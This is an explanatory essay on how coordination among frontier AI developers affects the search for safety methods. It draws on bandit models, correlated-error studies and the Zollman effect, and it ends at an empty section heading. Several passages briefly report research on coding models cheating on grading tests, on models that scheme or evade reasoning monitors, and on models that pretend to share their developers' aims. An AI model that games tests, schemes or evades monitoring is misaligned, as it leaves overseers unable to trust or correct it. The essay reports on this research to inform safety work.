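# How much coordination among AI developers is good for finding safe methods

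## What can AI developers coordinate on?

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They compete for customers, staff and investors, but they share a technical problem, since none of them has a method that reliably makes a very capable AI system do what its makers intend. They can work on this problem separately or coordinate, in ways that range from swapping test results to merging their projects. Whether coordination helps them find methods that work is partly a question about how to organise research, which economists and philosophers of science have studied in other fields.

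### Safety methods

A safety method is a technique for making an AI system behave as its developers intend, or for checking that it does. Some methods change how a model learns. Coding models can learn to cheat on the automated tests that grade their programs. Researchers writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* trained a model on examples of this cheating, using prompts that explicitly asked for it, and the model did not pick up the habit. Other methods monitor a model after training. A study on the same blog tested whether models could reason their way through a malicious task without detection, and found that monitoring both the written reasoning and the output prevented this. Interpretability methods try to read a model's internal activity directly. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that careful training and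 the ability to look inside a model play a large part in whether people keep control of it.

The monitoring study's finding was limited to current models, and the same limitation applies to the whole field. Researchers can only test a method on systems that exist, and the systems they worry about most do not exist yet. Even within one generation of models, a technique can help in some cases and hurt in others. When OpenAI (2025) tested several models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims that the user did not set, letting a model reason before answering did not always help. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off.

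People who follow the field closely disagree about how far off reliable methods are. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show the problems that matter. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models are informative enough that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that developers are a year or two away from methods they can be confident will align superintelligent AI (Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Experiments on present models can't settle this, because the dispute is over how well their results will apply to models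 that nobody has built. That uncertainty is the main reason to care how many different methods developers are trying.

### Five forms of coordination, and a sixth at the extreme

"Coordination" covers arrangements that have little in common beyond involving more than one company.

The loosest form of coordination is sharing results. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models, according to its *FMF Information Sharing*. Developers can also share without an agreement. For example, Anthropic published Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to build test environments for other models, and anyone can use it.

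Developers can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Neither had to adopt the other's way of making a model safe.

Third, developers could divide up research topics. For example, two developers might agree that one will work on interpretability and the other on monitoring, so that they do not both staff the same project.

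Common standards go further, because they bind each developer to the same requirements. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up their own standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

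Finally, developers can agree on how fast to make models more capable, or when to stop. For example, they can promise to pause development if a model crosses a set safety threshold, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists as one way to work together. In September 2026, Amodei proposed limiting the rate of progress itself. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal's general direction within a day.

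Rival developers could go further than all of these and build advanced AI together in a single joint project. OpenAI's Charter commits it to a conditional version of this. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Two items on Felstead's list, pooling computing power for safety work and jointly building models for use in safety tests, are small steps toward a joint project.

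### Two worries

People who want more coordination usually start from how rivalry affects each company's choices. Suppose a developer would like to test a model for another two months but believes a competitor will release in one. It may lose the market by waiting, and the competitor may be reasoning the same way. Both then release early, though both would have preferred that both wait. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, centers on this situation, which it describes as a collective action problem. Companies cooperate in the paper's sense by taking proper precautions, which they can do while still competing and are more likely to do if they trust their rivals to do the same.

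Rivalry also wastes effort. If two companies keep their safety research secret, both may spend a year on the same dead end, when the first to try it could have warned the other. Felstead gives avoiding redundant work as a reason to exchange alignment methods, and avoiding repeated mistakes as a reason to disclose incidents. The argument is good but easy to overstate, because some duplication is useful. A second team that repeats an experiment may find that the first result was luck.

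Even successful coordination may lead developers to settle on one safety method while the evidence for it is still thin, because they all see the same results, hire from the same pool and answer to the same standards. Work on the alternatives then dwindles. If the favoured method has a flaw that shows only in more capable systems, every developer has the flaw at once, and nobody has a tested replacement. Diversity of approaches protects against this, but it requires developers to pursue different methods whose failures are not linked, rather than variants of one technique.

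Felstead also counts "rapid adoption of effective safety techniques" among the benefits of sharing. That is a benefit if the techniques are effective, but sharing can also lead a group to quickly adopt a technique that only looks effective, and the two cases can be hard to tell apart at the time. He says collaboration would not make the companies' products and services all alike, because each would still focus on its strengths. That is plausible for products but less reassuring about safety methods, because there he has in mind a joint approach to research and development.

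Developers can converge on a method without an agreement. Amodei says Anthropic encourages other companies to copy its practices by publishing safety techniques they can adopt, and by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition can spread a method about as well as cooperation can, and it will spread an attractive method even if no one has compared it with the alternatives.

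### Why both worries can be right

The worries about corner-cutting and early convergence are compatible because coordination takes several forms, which affect the two problems differently. Corner-cutting depends mainly on time and incentives, while early convergence depends on who sees which results and who chooses the methods. The table shows the likely direction of each effect, inferred only from what the developers would be agreeing to.

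| Form of coordination | Effect on haste and repeated work | Effect on the variety of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing results | Less repeated work; little effect on haste | Can draw everyone to the early favourite |
| Testing each other's models | Makes a rival's carelessness easier to spot | Small, so long as each developer keeps its own tests |
| Dividing research topics | Less repeated work | Keeps several topics going, but with one team on each |
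| Common standards | Less to gain from skipping a required step | Depends on whether the standard names a result or a technique |
| Agreeing on pace | Less haste | Leaves the choice open and allows time to test more options |
| Single joint project | Ends the race among its members | One management chooses, unless it funds competing teams |

Arrangements in the same row can also differ in how strongly they push developers towards the same method. The categories in the Frontier Model Forum agreement mostly concern what can go wrong with a model, such as a trick for getting past its safeguards. Sharing this information helps developers avoid a weak method without steering them towards a particular replacement. A bulletin that ranked safety methods by early results would push developers much harder towards the same one. Similarly, a standard that requires an outside evaluator to be able to confirm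 that the model does not do X lets each company choose its own method, whereas a standard that prescribes a training technique does not.

Developers can also coordinate on testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. OpenAI reported that one benefit was that Anthropic's tests covered unfamiliar ground, including whistleblowing and a category called "bizarre behavior". It also concluded that more standardisation would make future rounds easier. That is probably true, but two companies with identical tests would learn less from each other, and both would tend to build models that pass those tests.

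The forms of coordination are also harder to separate than the table suggests. A company will keep to a limit on pace only if it can check that others do too, and checking requires some agreement on what to measure. Amodei treats outside evaluators with employee-like access as the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and the next step of his plan combines limits on progress with common safety standards. An agreement on pace could therefore end up influencing methods.

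### Exploration and exploitation

The worry about convergence rests on a trade-off between exploitation and exploration, which arises wherever people must act and learn at the same time. Exploitation means using the option that has done best so far, and exploration means trying a less familiar option to find out how good it is. Mathematicians call a repeated choice of this kind a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In the problem, a gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and can learn about a machine only by playing it.

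Suppose, for example, that method A is known to catch a dangerous behaviour in 60% of cases. Method B is new and equally likely to catch it in 80% or 30% of cases, so the best guess for B is 55%. A developer with only one case to handle should use A, but a developer with hundreds should try B first. Twenty cases are nearly always enough to tell whether B's rate is 80% or 30%, and using B for them means missing one more case on average than with A (20 times 5 percentage points). If B turns out to be better, the developer gains 20 points on each later case, and if it is worse, they can return to A. The average gain is therefore 10 points per later case, which makes up for the expected loss after ten more cases.

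Suppose that B is the better method but its first trial fails, as happens one time in five. By Bayes' rule, the estimated chance that B succeeds falls from 55% to about 41%, and a developer thinking only of the next case goes back to A. If every developer sees that failure and reasons the same way, nobody tries B again, and the mistake lasts because only further trials of B could correct it. Each developer also has some reason to wait for another to go first, because whoever tries B bears the burden of the trial while everyone who sees the result learns from it.

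Safety research differs from the slot machine problem in two ways. A gambler sees the payout at once, but a safety method can pass every test on today's models and fail on a later one, so developers need to keep exploring even after a long record of success. Developers also don't have to choose a single method. They can combine several in one product while studying others in the laboratory, which lets them explore without putting the public at risk in every trial.

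### What kinds of evidence exist

Evidence on how much coordination helps comes from five kinds of work. All of it is indirect, because no one can observe how the same AI industry would have developed with a different amount of coordination.

Computer simulations model researchers who choose between options and see some or all of one another's results. The modeller can change one feature, such as who sees which results, and hold the rest fixed. Simulations can show that a mechanism is possible and which assumptions it needs, but not whether real laboratories satisfy those assumptions. Economic models predict what self-interested firms would do given certain costs and rewards. They are good for finding the direction of an incentive's effect but much less reliable for its size, which depends on numbers the modeller usually has to assume.

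Group experiments use real people instead of artificial ones. Researchers give small groups a puzzle and vary how much of the others' answers each member sees, so they know what caused any difference in the results. But the puzzles tend to be short, and someone already knows the answer.

The conduct of AI companies is the most direct evidence, but there are few companies, there is no comparison group, and much of the record comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions from its tests of Anthropic's models, partly because it knew its own models much better. Announcements are even weaker evidence. When the industry's leaders endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, Berkowitz noted that it was not yet clear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

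Other industries have coordinated on safety for decades, and their experience can show whether rivals keep safety agreements, and for how long. For example, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators created and funded a body that evaluates plants and shares its findings within the industry. Askell, Brundage and Clark cite this case in their article for OpenAI. Such cases reveal less about the search for new methods, because the nuclear operators already had a fair idea of what a well-run plant looked like and mostly needed to bring every plant up to that standard.

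## Should developers try different safety methods or all use the same one?

Trying different safety methods helps most while developers are still looking for one that works, because if one developer finds it, the others can use it too. Once they deploy powerful systems, using different methods can add risk if a single failure is enough to harm everyone.

### Searching for a method

Suppose three developers each have a 30% chance of finding a safety method that works on much more capable models. If they all try the same method, they succeed or fail together, so the chance that anyone finds a working method is 30%. If they try different methods and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 65.7%.

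If n developers make independent attempts and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Each additional developer raises that chance by less than the one before. If p is 30%, the second developer adds 21 percentage points, the third adds 14.7, and a fourth would add 10.3.

The average number of successes is 0.9 whether the three developers try different methods or the same one. If they all use the same method, either all three succeed or none do, and the second and third successes are mostly redundant.

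The gain disappears if the other developers never learn of the success or don't adopt it. The economist Scott Barrett distinguishes goods that depend on the single best effort, such as knowledge or asteroid defence, from goods that depend on the weakest link, such as eradicating a disease. The research group AI Impacts (2016) classes the technical side of AI safety, taken in isolation, as a best-effort good. That fits the discovery of a safe method, but its use may be closer to a weakest-link good. Suppose everyone is safe only if all three developers use a working method. If they search separately, those whose methods fail must recognise one that works and switch to it. On the numbers above, if the chance that they all do so is below roughly 45%, the developers would do better to use the same method from the start.

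When developers try different safety methods, it can be hard to tell which one is best. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 AI models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Choosing among safety methods is harder, because researchers can't check how well they work on models that don't exist yet.

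Trying several methods also leaves fewer resources for each. The 30% figure for a shared method leaves out the staff and computing power that the second and third teams would add. Suppose the whole industry's budget would give one method a 60% chance of working. If a third of the budget gives a third of the chance, three separate methods have a 20% chance each, and the chance that at least one works is 48.8%, so funding one method is better. If the first third of the money brings most of the progress, and each method has a 40% chance, splitting the budget raises the total to 78.4%. Concentrating is probably better for methods that need expensive experiments on the largest models, and splitting is probably better for early ideas that a few people can test on small models. Economists have modeled whether competing firms strike this balance on their own.

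### Deploying a method

Now suppose that each developer's method has a 10% chance of failing and that any one failure harms everyone. If three developers use independent methods, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. If they share a method, it is 10%. The average number of failures is 0.3 either way, but developers who share a method all fail together or not at all, which is safer if one failure does as much damage as three.

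If one failure is not enough for disaster, independent methods become safer than a shared one. Suppose two sound systems can contain a faulty one, so that disaster takes at least two failures. The risk is then 2.8% with independent methods and still 10% with a shared one. On these numbers, a shared method is safer only if the chance that a single failure would be enough is above about 30%. Above that threshold, developers would do best to search widely and then settle on the best method, a sequence close to what philosophers of science call transient diversity.

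People disagree about whether one unsafe AI would be enough to cause a catastrophe. This came up in the discussion of Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence. One commenter compared each project to a draw from an urn containing safe and unsafe AIs, and wanted as few draws as possible. The commenter thought attack was easier than defence, so a safe system that arrived three months before an unsafe one might not be able to stop it. Another participant replied that each project is also another attempt at making AI safe, and that an unsafe system is less worrying among powerful safe ones than on its own. They disagree mostly about whether safe systems could defend against an unsafe one, which can't be worked out from the number of projects alone.

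Variety has a clearer advantage when harm requires every safeguard to fail. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users send it, and monitor what it produces. Engineers call this defence in depth, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it may be necessary because individual safeguards have limitations. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail once in ten billion cases. If they all fail under the same conditions, the risk is still 10%, the same as with one safeguard. The same reasoning applies when one company's system checks another's.

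### Partly linked failures

Real methods fall between complete independence and complete overlap. In one simple model, each of n attempts succeeds with probability p. With probability c, a common cause makes them all succeed or all fail together, and otherwise their outcomes are independent. The chance of at least one success is then cp + (1 − c)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ), and c is also the correlation between any two outcomes.

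| Outcome with three developers or safeguards | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one search succeeds (30% chance each) | 65.7% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 30% |
| At least one deployed method fails (10% chance each) | 27.1% | 25.4% | 18.6% | 10% |
| All three safeguards fail (10% chance each) | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% | 10% |

A weak link between outcomes (c = 0.1) lowers the chance that a search succeeds by less than four percentage points, but it makes three layered safeguards about eleven times as likely to all fail.

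A less reliable safeguard can add more protection than a more reliable one if its failures are less correlated with those of existing safeguards. If two safeguards fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). For a developer whose existing safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding a second that also fails 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.8, leaves a joint failure rate of 8.2%. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, but independently of the first, leaves 3%. Dung and Mai argue on these grounds that researchers should often prefer methods with unusual weaknesses to more reliable ones that share the weaknesses of existing methods.

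Models from different suppliers may not be much more independent in practice than models from the same one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often pairs of AI models both accepted the same false claim, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer who chose one model to check another by family alone would overlook most of what affects it, including how accurate the checker is.

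### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms with shared components. If every employer used the same hiring software, an applicant it wrongly rejected would get no interviews anywhere. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that sharing an algorithm can leave society worse off even when that algorithm is individually better than the alternatives, as *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) recounts.

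Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. If that trend continues, better models will be worse at catching each other's errors than their accuracy suggests.

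In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used a panel of nine models from seven families to classify the relationship between pairs of sentences. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By a standard formula, a panel of k judges with an average error correlation of φ is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above about 2.6.

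These measurements depend on how much agreement one would expect anyway. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of monoculture can nearly vanish when the analyst changes the baseline for independence, or the set of models and questions. For example, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But an event that nobody could have foreseen pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, so forecasters who worked separately would also show a high correlation. Kohli's result is more robust because it accounts for differences in question difficulty. Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about the answers, explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset.

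Teams that work separately can still make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers independently wrote a missile-launch program from the same specification, and their programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. They traced many of these shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had received. Safety methods could share a flaw in the same way. If all developers train their models towards the same mistaken description of good behaviour, using different training techniques won't correct it.

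Still, majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This is consistent with Kohli's panel doing no better than its best member, because Ron and colleagues compared their groups with the average program. Variety mainly protects against picking a bad option, which matters more when nobody knows in advance which option is best.

Dung and Mai provide the closest evidence on safety methods themselves. They compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three inexpensive methods train a model on ratings from people, ratings from another AI, or supervision from a weaker model. Five of the seven conditions threaten all three methods, including the possibility that the model only pretends to share its developers' aims. The comparison, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, rests on their judgement rather than experiments. But it suggests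 that a developer could use all three methods and get much less protection than it would expect from three.

### The case for similar systems

Some people who worry about AI risk think it is lucky that the leading developers build such similar systems. Most are neural networks of the same basic design, the transformer, which companies train on huge amounts of internet text and offer to the public as chatbots. They argue that four companies using different designs create four chances of disaster, while four using the same design create only one. This argument implies that secrecy adds risk, because companies that can't see each other's research may develop different designs.

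This argument uses the same arithmetic as the one about deployment, and it also depends on the assumption that one failure is enough. A second argument for similarity doesn't depend on that assumption. Outside researchers have only one kind of system to study, so an interpretability technique that works on one company's transformer has a good chance of working on another's. If some companies used a different design, researchers might have to start again for each of them.

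Both arguments are about the design of AI systems, and developers with similar systems can still pursue different safety methods. A shared design helps them search for safe methods, because they can compare methods more fairly and adopt a rival's successful one more easily. But every method then has to work despite the same design weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute much of the overlap between the three inexpensive methods to the training process all three build on.

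Avoiding that overlap may require a different kind of AI. Scientist AI, one of the proposals on Dung and Mai's list, would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. They judge that it avoids four of the seven conditions, including pretence and dangerous generalisation from training, the second of which threatens the other six methods. They also expect such systems to be much less capable than today's models for the foreseeable future, so a company that built one would risk falling behind. They think publicly funded projects are better placed to try it.

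## Can sharing results make researchers settle on the wrong method?

In computer simulations, sharing results can make researchers settle on the wrong method, because they may all drop a good one after seeing the same unlucky results. Groups whose members see fewer of each other's results avoid this mistake more often, but take longer to agree. Philosophers of science call this the Zollman effect, after Kevin Zollman of Carnegie Mellon University. Later studies found the effect only on hard problems, and identified ways to prevent the mistake that have smaller drawbacks than hiding results.

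### The model

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal introduced the model in 1998, and *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman 2007) used it to study scientists. It is a bandit problem with several players who can watch each other. Everyone knows that option A succeeds half the time. Option B is new, and its success rate is either 0.5 + e or 0.5 − e, where e is small. B is the better option, but nobody knows that at the start.

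Each researcher begins with a random belief between 0 and 1, which is the probability they give to B being better. Each round then has three steps:

1. Researchers whose belief is above 0.5 try B n times. The rest try A n times.
2. All researchers look at their own results and those of their neighbours, meaning the colleagues they share results with.
3. They use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs on everything they have seen.

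Researchers learn nothing from trials of A, because everyone already knows its success rate. So once everyone's confidence that B is better has fallen below 0.5, nobody gathers new evidence about B and the group uses A forever. Otherwise, the simulation ends when everyone is nearly certain that B is better.

The only lasting mistake a group can make in this model is to abandon a good new method. If B were the worse option, the researchers using it would keep collecting evidence against it until they gave it up.

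Zollman compared three networks. In a cycle, the researchers form a ring and each shares results with the two on either side. A wheel is a cycle plus one researcher at the hub who shares results with everyone. In a complete network, everyone shares with everyone. Researchers reached the right answer most often in the cycle and least often in the complete network, but they were fastest in the complete network. Zollman found the same trade-off when he simulated every possible network of six researchers.

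### How bad luck ends the search

Suppose e is 0.001, as in Zollman's simulations, so that B works 50.1% of the time, and each researcher runs 1,000 trials a round. A success is slightly more likely if B is the better option, so it multiplies the odds in B's favour by 0.501/0.499, or about 1.004. A failure divides them by the same number. After k successes in n trials, the researcher has therefore multiplied the odds by

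(0.501/0.499)^(2k − n).

Suppose a researcher with a belief of 0.55, or odds of 1.22 to 1, sees 480 successes in 1,000 trials. The exponent is −40, which multiplies the odds by 0.85. The belief falls to about 0.51, and the researcher keeps testing. If a neighbour then shares a batch with the same result, the belief falls to about 0.47 and the researcher stops testing. About one in ten batches has 480 successes or fewer.

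Sharing also makes it more likely that everyone stops testing B together. Suppose ten researchers all start at 0.55. Working alone, each has about a 5% chance of stopping after the first round. If they pool their results, their beliefs move together, and the chance that all ten stop is about 24%. Even their combined 10,000 trials are too few to show reliably that B is better, because B's advantage adds only ten successes on average, while chance typically shifts the total by about fifty. On the cycle, each researcher sees three batches and has about a 15% chance of stopping, but the chance that all ten stop in the same round is below 1%. On average, eight or nine keep testing B, and their results can persuade the others to resume.

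If B is better, the chance that the results ever shift the odds against it by a factor of r is at most 1 in r, however long the testing lasts. A researcher who starts with a belief of 0.9 that B is better, or odds of 9 to 1, therefore has at most a 1-in-9 chance of ever giving up on B. In a complete network everyone sees the same results, so the researcher most confident in B is the last to give up. If starting beliefs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the group's chance of failure is at most about 11% with ten researchers and 1% with a hundred. In simulations with Zollman's settings, ten researchers settle on B about 89% of the time in a complete network, which is close to that limit, and about 97% of the time in a cycle.

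### Transient diversity

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman argued that a group's members need to disagree for a while before they settle on an option. A sparse network allows this because misleading results reach only a few people at a time, while good results still reach everyone eventually.

Stubbornness can also keep researchers from settling too early. In the 2010 version of the model, researchers thought B's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, and they held their starting beliefs about as firmly as if they had already seen a few trials. When Zollman made those beliefs much firmer, the ranking of the networks reversed and the complete network did best. Frey and Šešelja point out in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* that this reversal depends on when the simulation stops. Given enough time, stubborn researchers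 in every network end up on the right option, because they keep testing both until the evidence is clear.

Stubborn researchers who also hear little from each other can take so long to agree that their diversity is hardly transient. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of the field, Zollman (2025) warns that many social methods of preserving diversity have serious drawbacks. All of them delay agreement, and some tend to split a community into camps.

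### When the effect disappears

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a much wider range of settings. Zollman had set B's success rate at 0.501 throughout. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage shrank quickly as that rate rose. The middle column of the table shows why.

| B's success rate | Effect of an average batch on the odds that B is better | Cycle's advantage over the complete network |
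|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | Multiplies them by 1.008 | About 8 percentage points |
| 51% | Multiplies them by 2.2 | Under 2 points |
| 52.5% | Multiplies them by about 150 | None |

At 52.5%, one typical batch is nearly enough to settle the question, so a sparse network has little to protect against. At 50.1%, a lone researcher who starts out 55% sure would need about 550 average batches to become 99% sure.

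Large groups also need less protection against settling on the wrong method. With B at 50.1% and 100 researchers, the complete network succeeded 99.12% of the time and the cycle 100%. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle took 1,977. If a round lasted a week, the complete network would take less than five months and the cycle about 38 years.

With B at 51%, the cycle's advantage grew as Rosenstock and colleagues reduced the number of trials per round, because the simulated researchers were updating on short runs that often made the worse method look better. They concluded that less sharing helps only when the group is small, data are scarce and the options are hard to tell apart. But the complete network never did better than the cycle in these simulations, so the cycle may still have an advantage under other conditions that is too small to detect.

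The preprint of *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) called reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation". The published paper says only that the results should lower confidence in the effect's importance to some degree. The milder version seems right, since nobody knows how many real research problems are as hard as Zollman's. But even for hard problems, the paper objects that hiding data is an odd remedy when good data are scarce. Researchers can use everyone's results and still avoid giving up too early by being more stubborn, continuing to try options that look worse, or requiring more evidence before they rule anything out.

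Two further sets of simulations support this. In a variant that Kummerfeld and Zollman published in 2016, researchers usually took the option that had worked best so far but sometimes tried the other. When Rosenstock and colleagues repeated it with eight researchers, the cycle did better when the exploration rate was 5% and the complete network did better when it was 35%. Both advantages shrank as the problem became easier. In some of Frey and Šešelja's runs, researchers switched options only after the other had looked better for ten rounds. In others, researchers treated the options as equally good unless the estimated success rates differed by more than 0.1. Either change removed the cycle's advantage in speed, and sometimes the complete network became faster.

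In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared reducing connections between researchers with four other influences on accuracy: the size of the community, the strength of starting beliefs, the way researchers learn, and weak ties between them. They found that reducing connections was only one way to improve accuracy, and that gains often took a lot of resources. So protecting a group from early agreement often takes a lot of resources even when everyone shares all their results.

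### The peptic ulcer case

Zollman's 2010 paper opened with a case from medicine. In the early twentieth century, some researchers thought bacteria caused peptic ulcers, while others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in the stomach lining. On the usual account, his study ended research on the bacterial hypothesis for about 30 years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of ulcers. Palmer's staining method was unsuitable for detecting this kind of bacterium. Zollman suggested that things might have gone better if fewer people had read the study.

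However, researchers seem to have abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer's study could have persuaded them to. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched the text of 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer published. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a variant of it.

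Radomski and colleagues list several more likely reasons. Surgeons had found that cutting the nerve that controls acid production treated ulcers well. Ulcers became common among soldiers during the Second World War, and many doctors blamed stress. Two researchers had also each named a particular microbe as the cause of ulcers, but later scientists could not reproduce their findings.

The search may have missed some bacterial research, because it covered only journal articles in one database and software had assigned the subject labels to nearly half of the entries. It also doesn't establish when or why the hypothesis lost support. But it removes the standard example of the Zollman effect, and Radomski and colleagues think a replacement will be hard to find. Scientists neglected continental drift and Mendel's genetics for a long time, but not because a misleading result had spread too widely.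 When an error spreads widely, more people can notice it, and usually a controversy follows in which both sides keep working.

The early failed attempts to identify the microbe suggest a different danger. The researchers had the right general idea but the wrong bacteria, and their failures seem to have discredited the whole approach. Bala and Goyal's model can't represent this, because its option B is a single method with one success rate. A safety method usually has many versions, and developers could easily reject all of them after a poor first attempt. To prevent that, they need to know exactly which version failed, which is a reason to share more detail.

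Frey and Šešelja adapted the model to the usual account of the ulcer case. In the simulations that matched it, researchers in the cycle network spent less time agreeing on the wrong theory than those in the complete network. Making researchers more cautious about switching theories sometimes helped more than changing the network did. But if Palmer's study was not what ended the research, the simulations model events that didn't happen. Šešelja co-wrote both papers.

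### Who gains from withholding results

Companies often read published research without publishing their own. The philosopher Jingyi Wu modelled this in 2022 by adding to the bandit model a small group that sees everyone's results and shares none with outsiders. Members of this group reached the right answer more often than they would have by sharing. The other researchers had less evidence, so they spent longer testing options they would otherwise have dropped. The withholding group learned from those extra trials, and only that group benefited.

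A frontier developer could be in the same position as Wu's withholders. It can read academic papers and its rivals' publications, keep its own negative results to itself, and benefit while others repeat the work. So if secrecy works well for a developer, that isn't evidence that it helps the field.

If everyone withholds results, the advantage is lost, because most developers can end up with the worse method even when some find the better one. Suppose ten researchers work in complete isolation, with random starting beliefs. On average, half of them start below 0.5 and never try B. Some of the others have bad luck and stop, so a given researcher has up to a 69% chance of ending up with A. The chance that at least one of the ten settles on B is still at least 97%, compared with 89% for a complete network. But in a typical run only three or four of the ten are using B at the end, and the rest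 never hear that it works.

When researchers share results, each has more reason to let someone else try an unpromising option first. Zollman's 2025 review treats this as a public goods problem. Sharing therefore works better if somebody also funds trials of such options.

Secrecy is even less attractive when some researchers want a particular answer. In 2015, Holman and Bruner added to the model researchers who only tried to win others over to their own view, and found that well-connected networks did better. A developer that sells a product built on one safety method has a reason to make that method look good. Its rivals are harder to mislead if they can see everyone else's evidence.

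### Copying choices without seeing the evidence

Researchers in the bandit model see each other's data, but developers often see only what a rival has chosen to do, which can mislead a group in a different way. Zollman's review illustrates this with a bag that contains either mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and then announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first person says red, and the second draws two blues and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so the six marbles are either evenly split or mostly red. The second person therefore says red too. Anyone later who draws two blues and one red will do the same, and the whole group can end up saying red when most of the marbles they drew were blue.

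Economists call this an information cascade. Each person in the line reasons correctly, but the group still fails to use most of the information its members have. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) proves that extra connections can help or hurt when people learn from one another's behaviour, depending on what kind of information each person has.

When researchers copy each other's choices without seeing the evidence behind them, the remedy is to share the evidence too. For example, when Anthropic's recruits tell other companies which practice attracted them, rivals who copy it learn that candidates like it, but not whether it works. If developers are going to imitate each other anyway, it is safer for them to read the test results first.

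### Sharing verdicts as well as results

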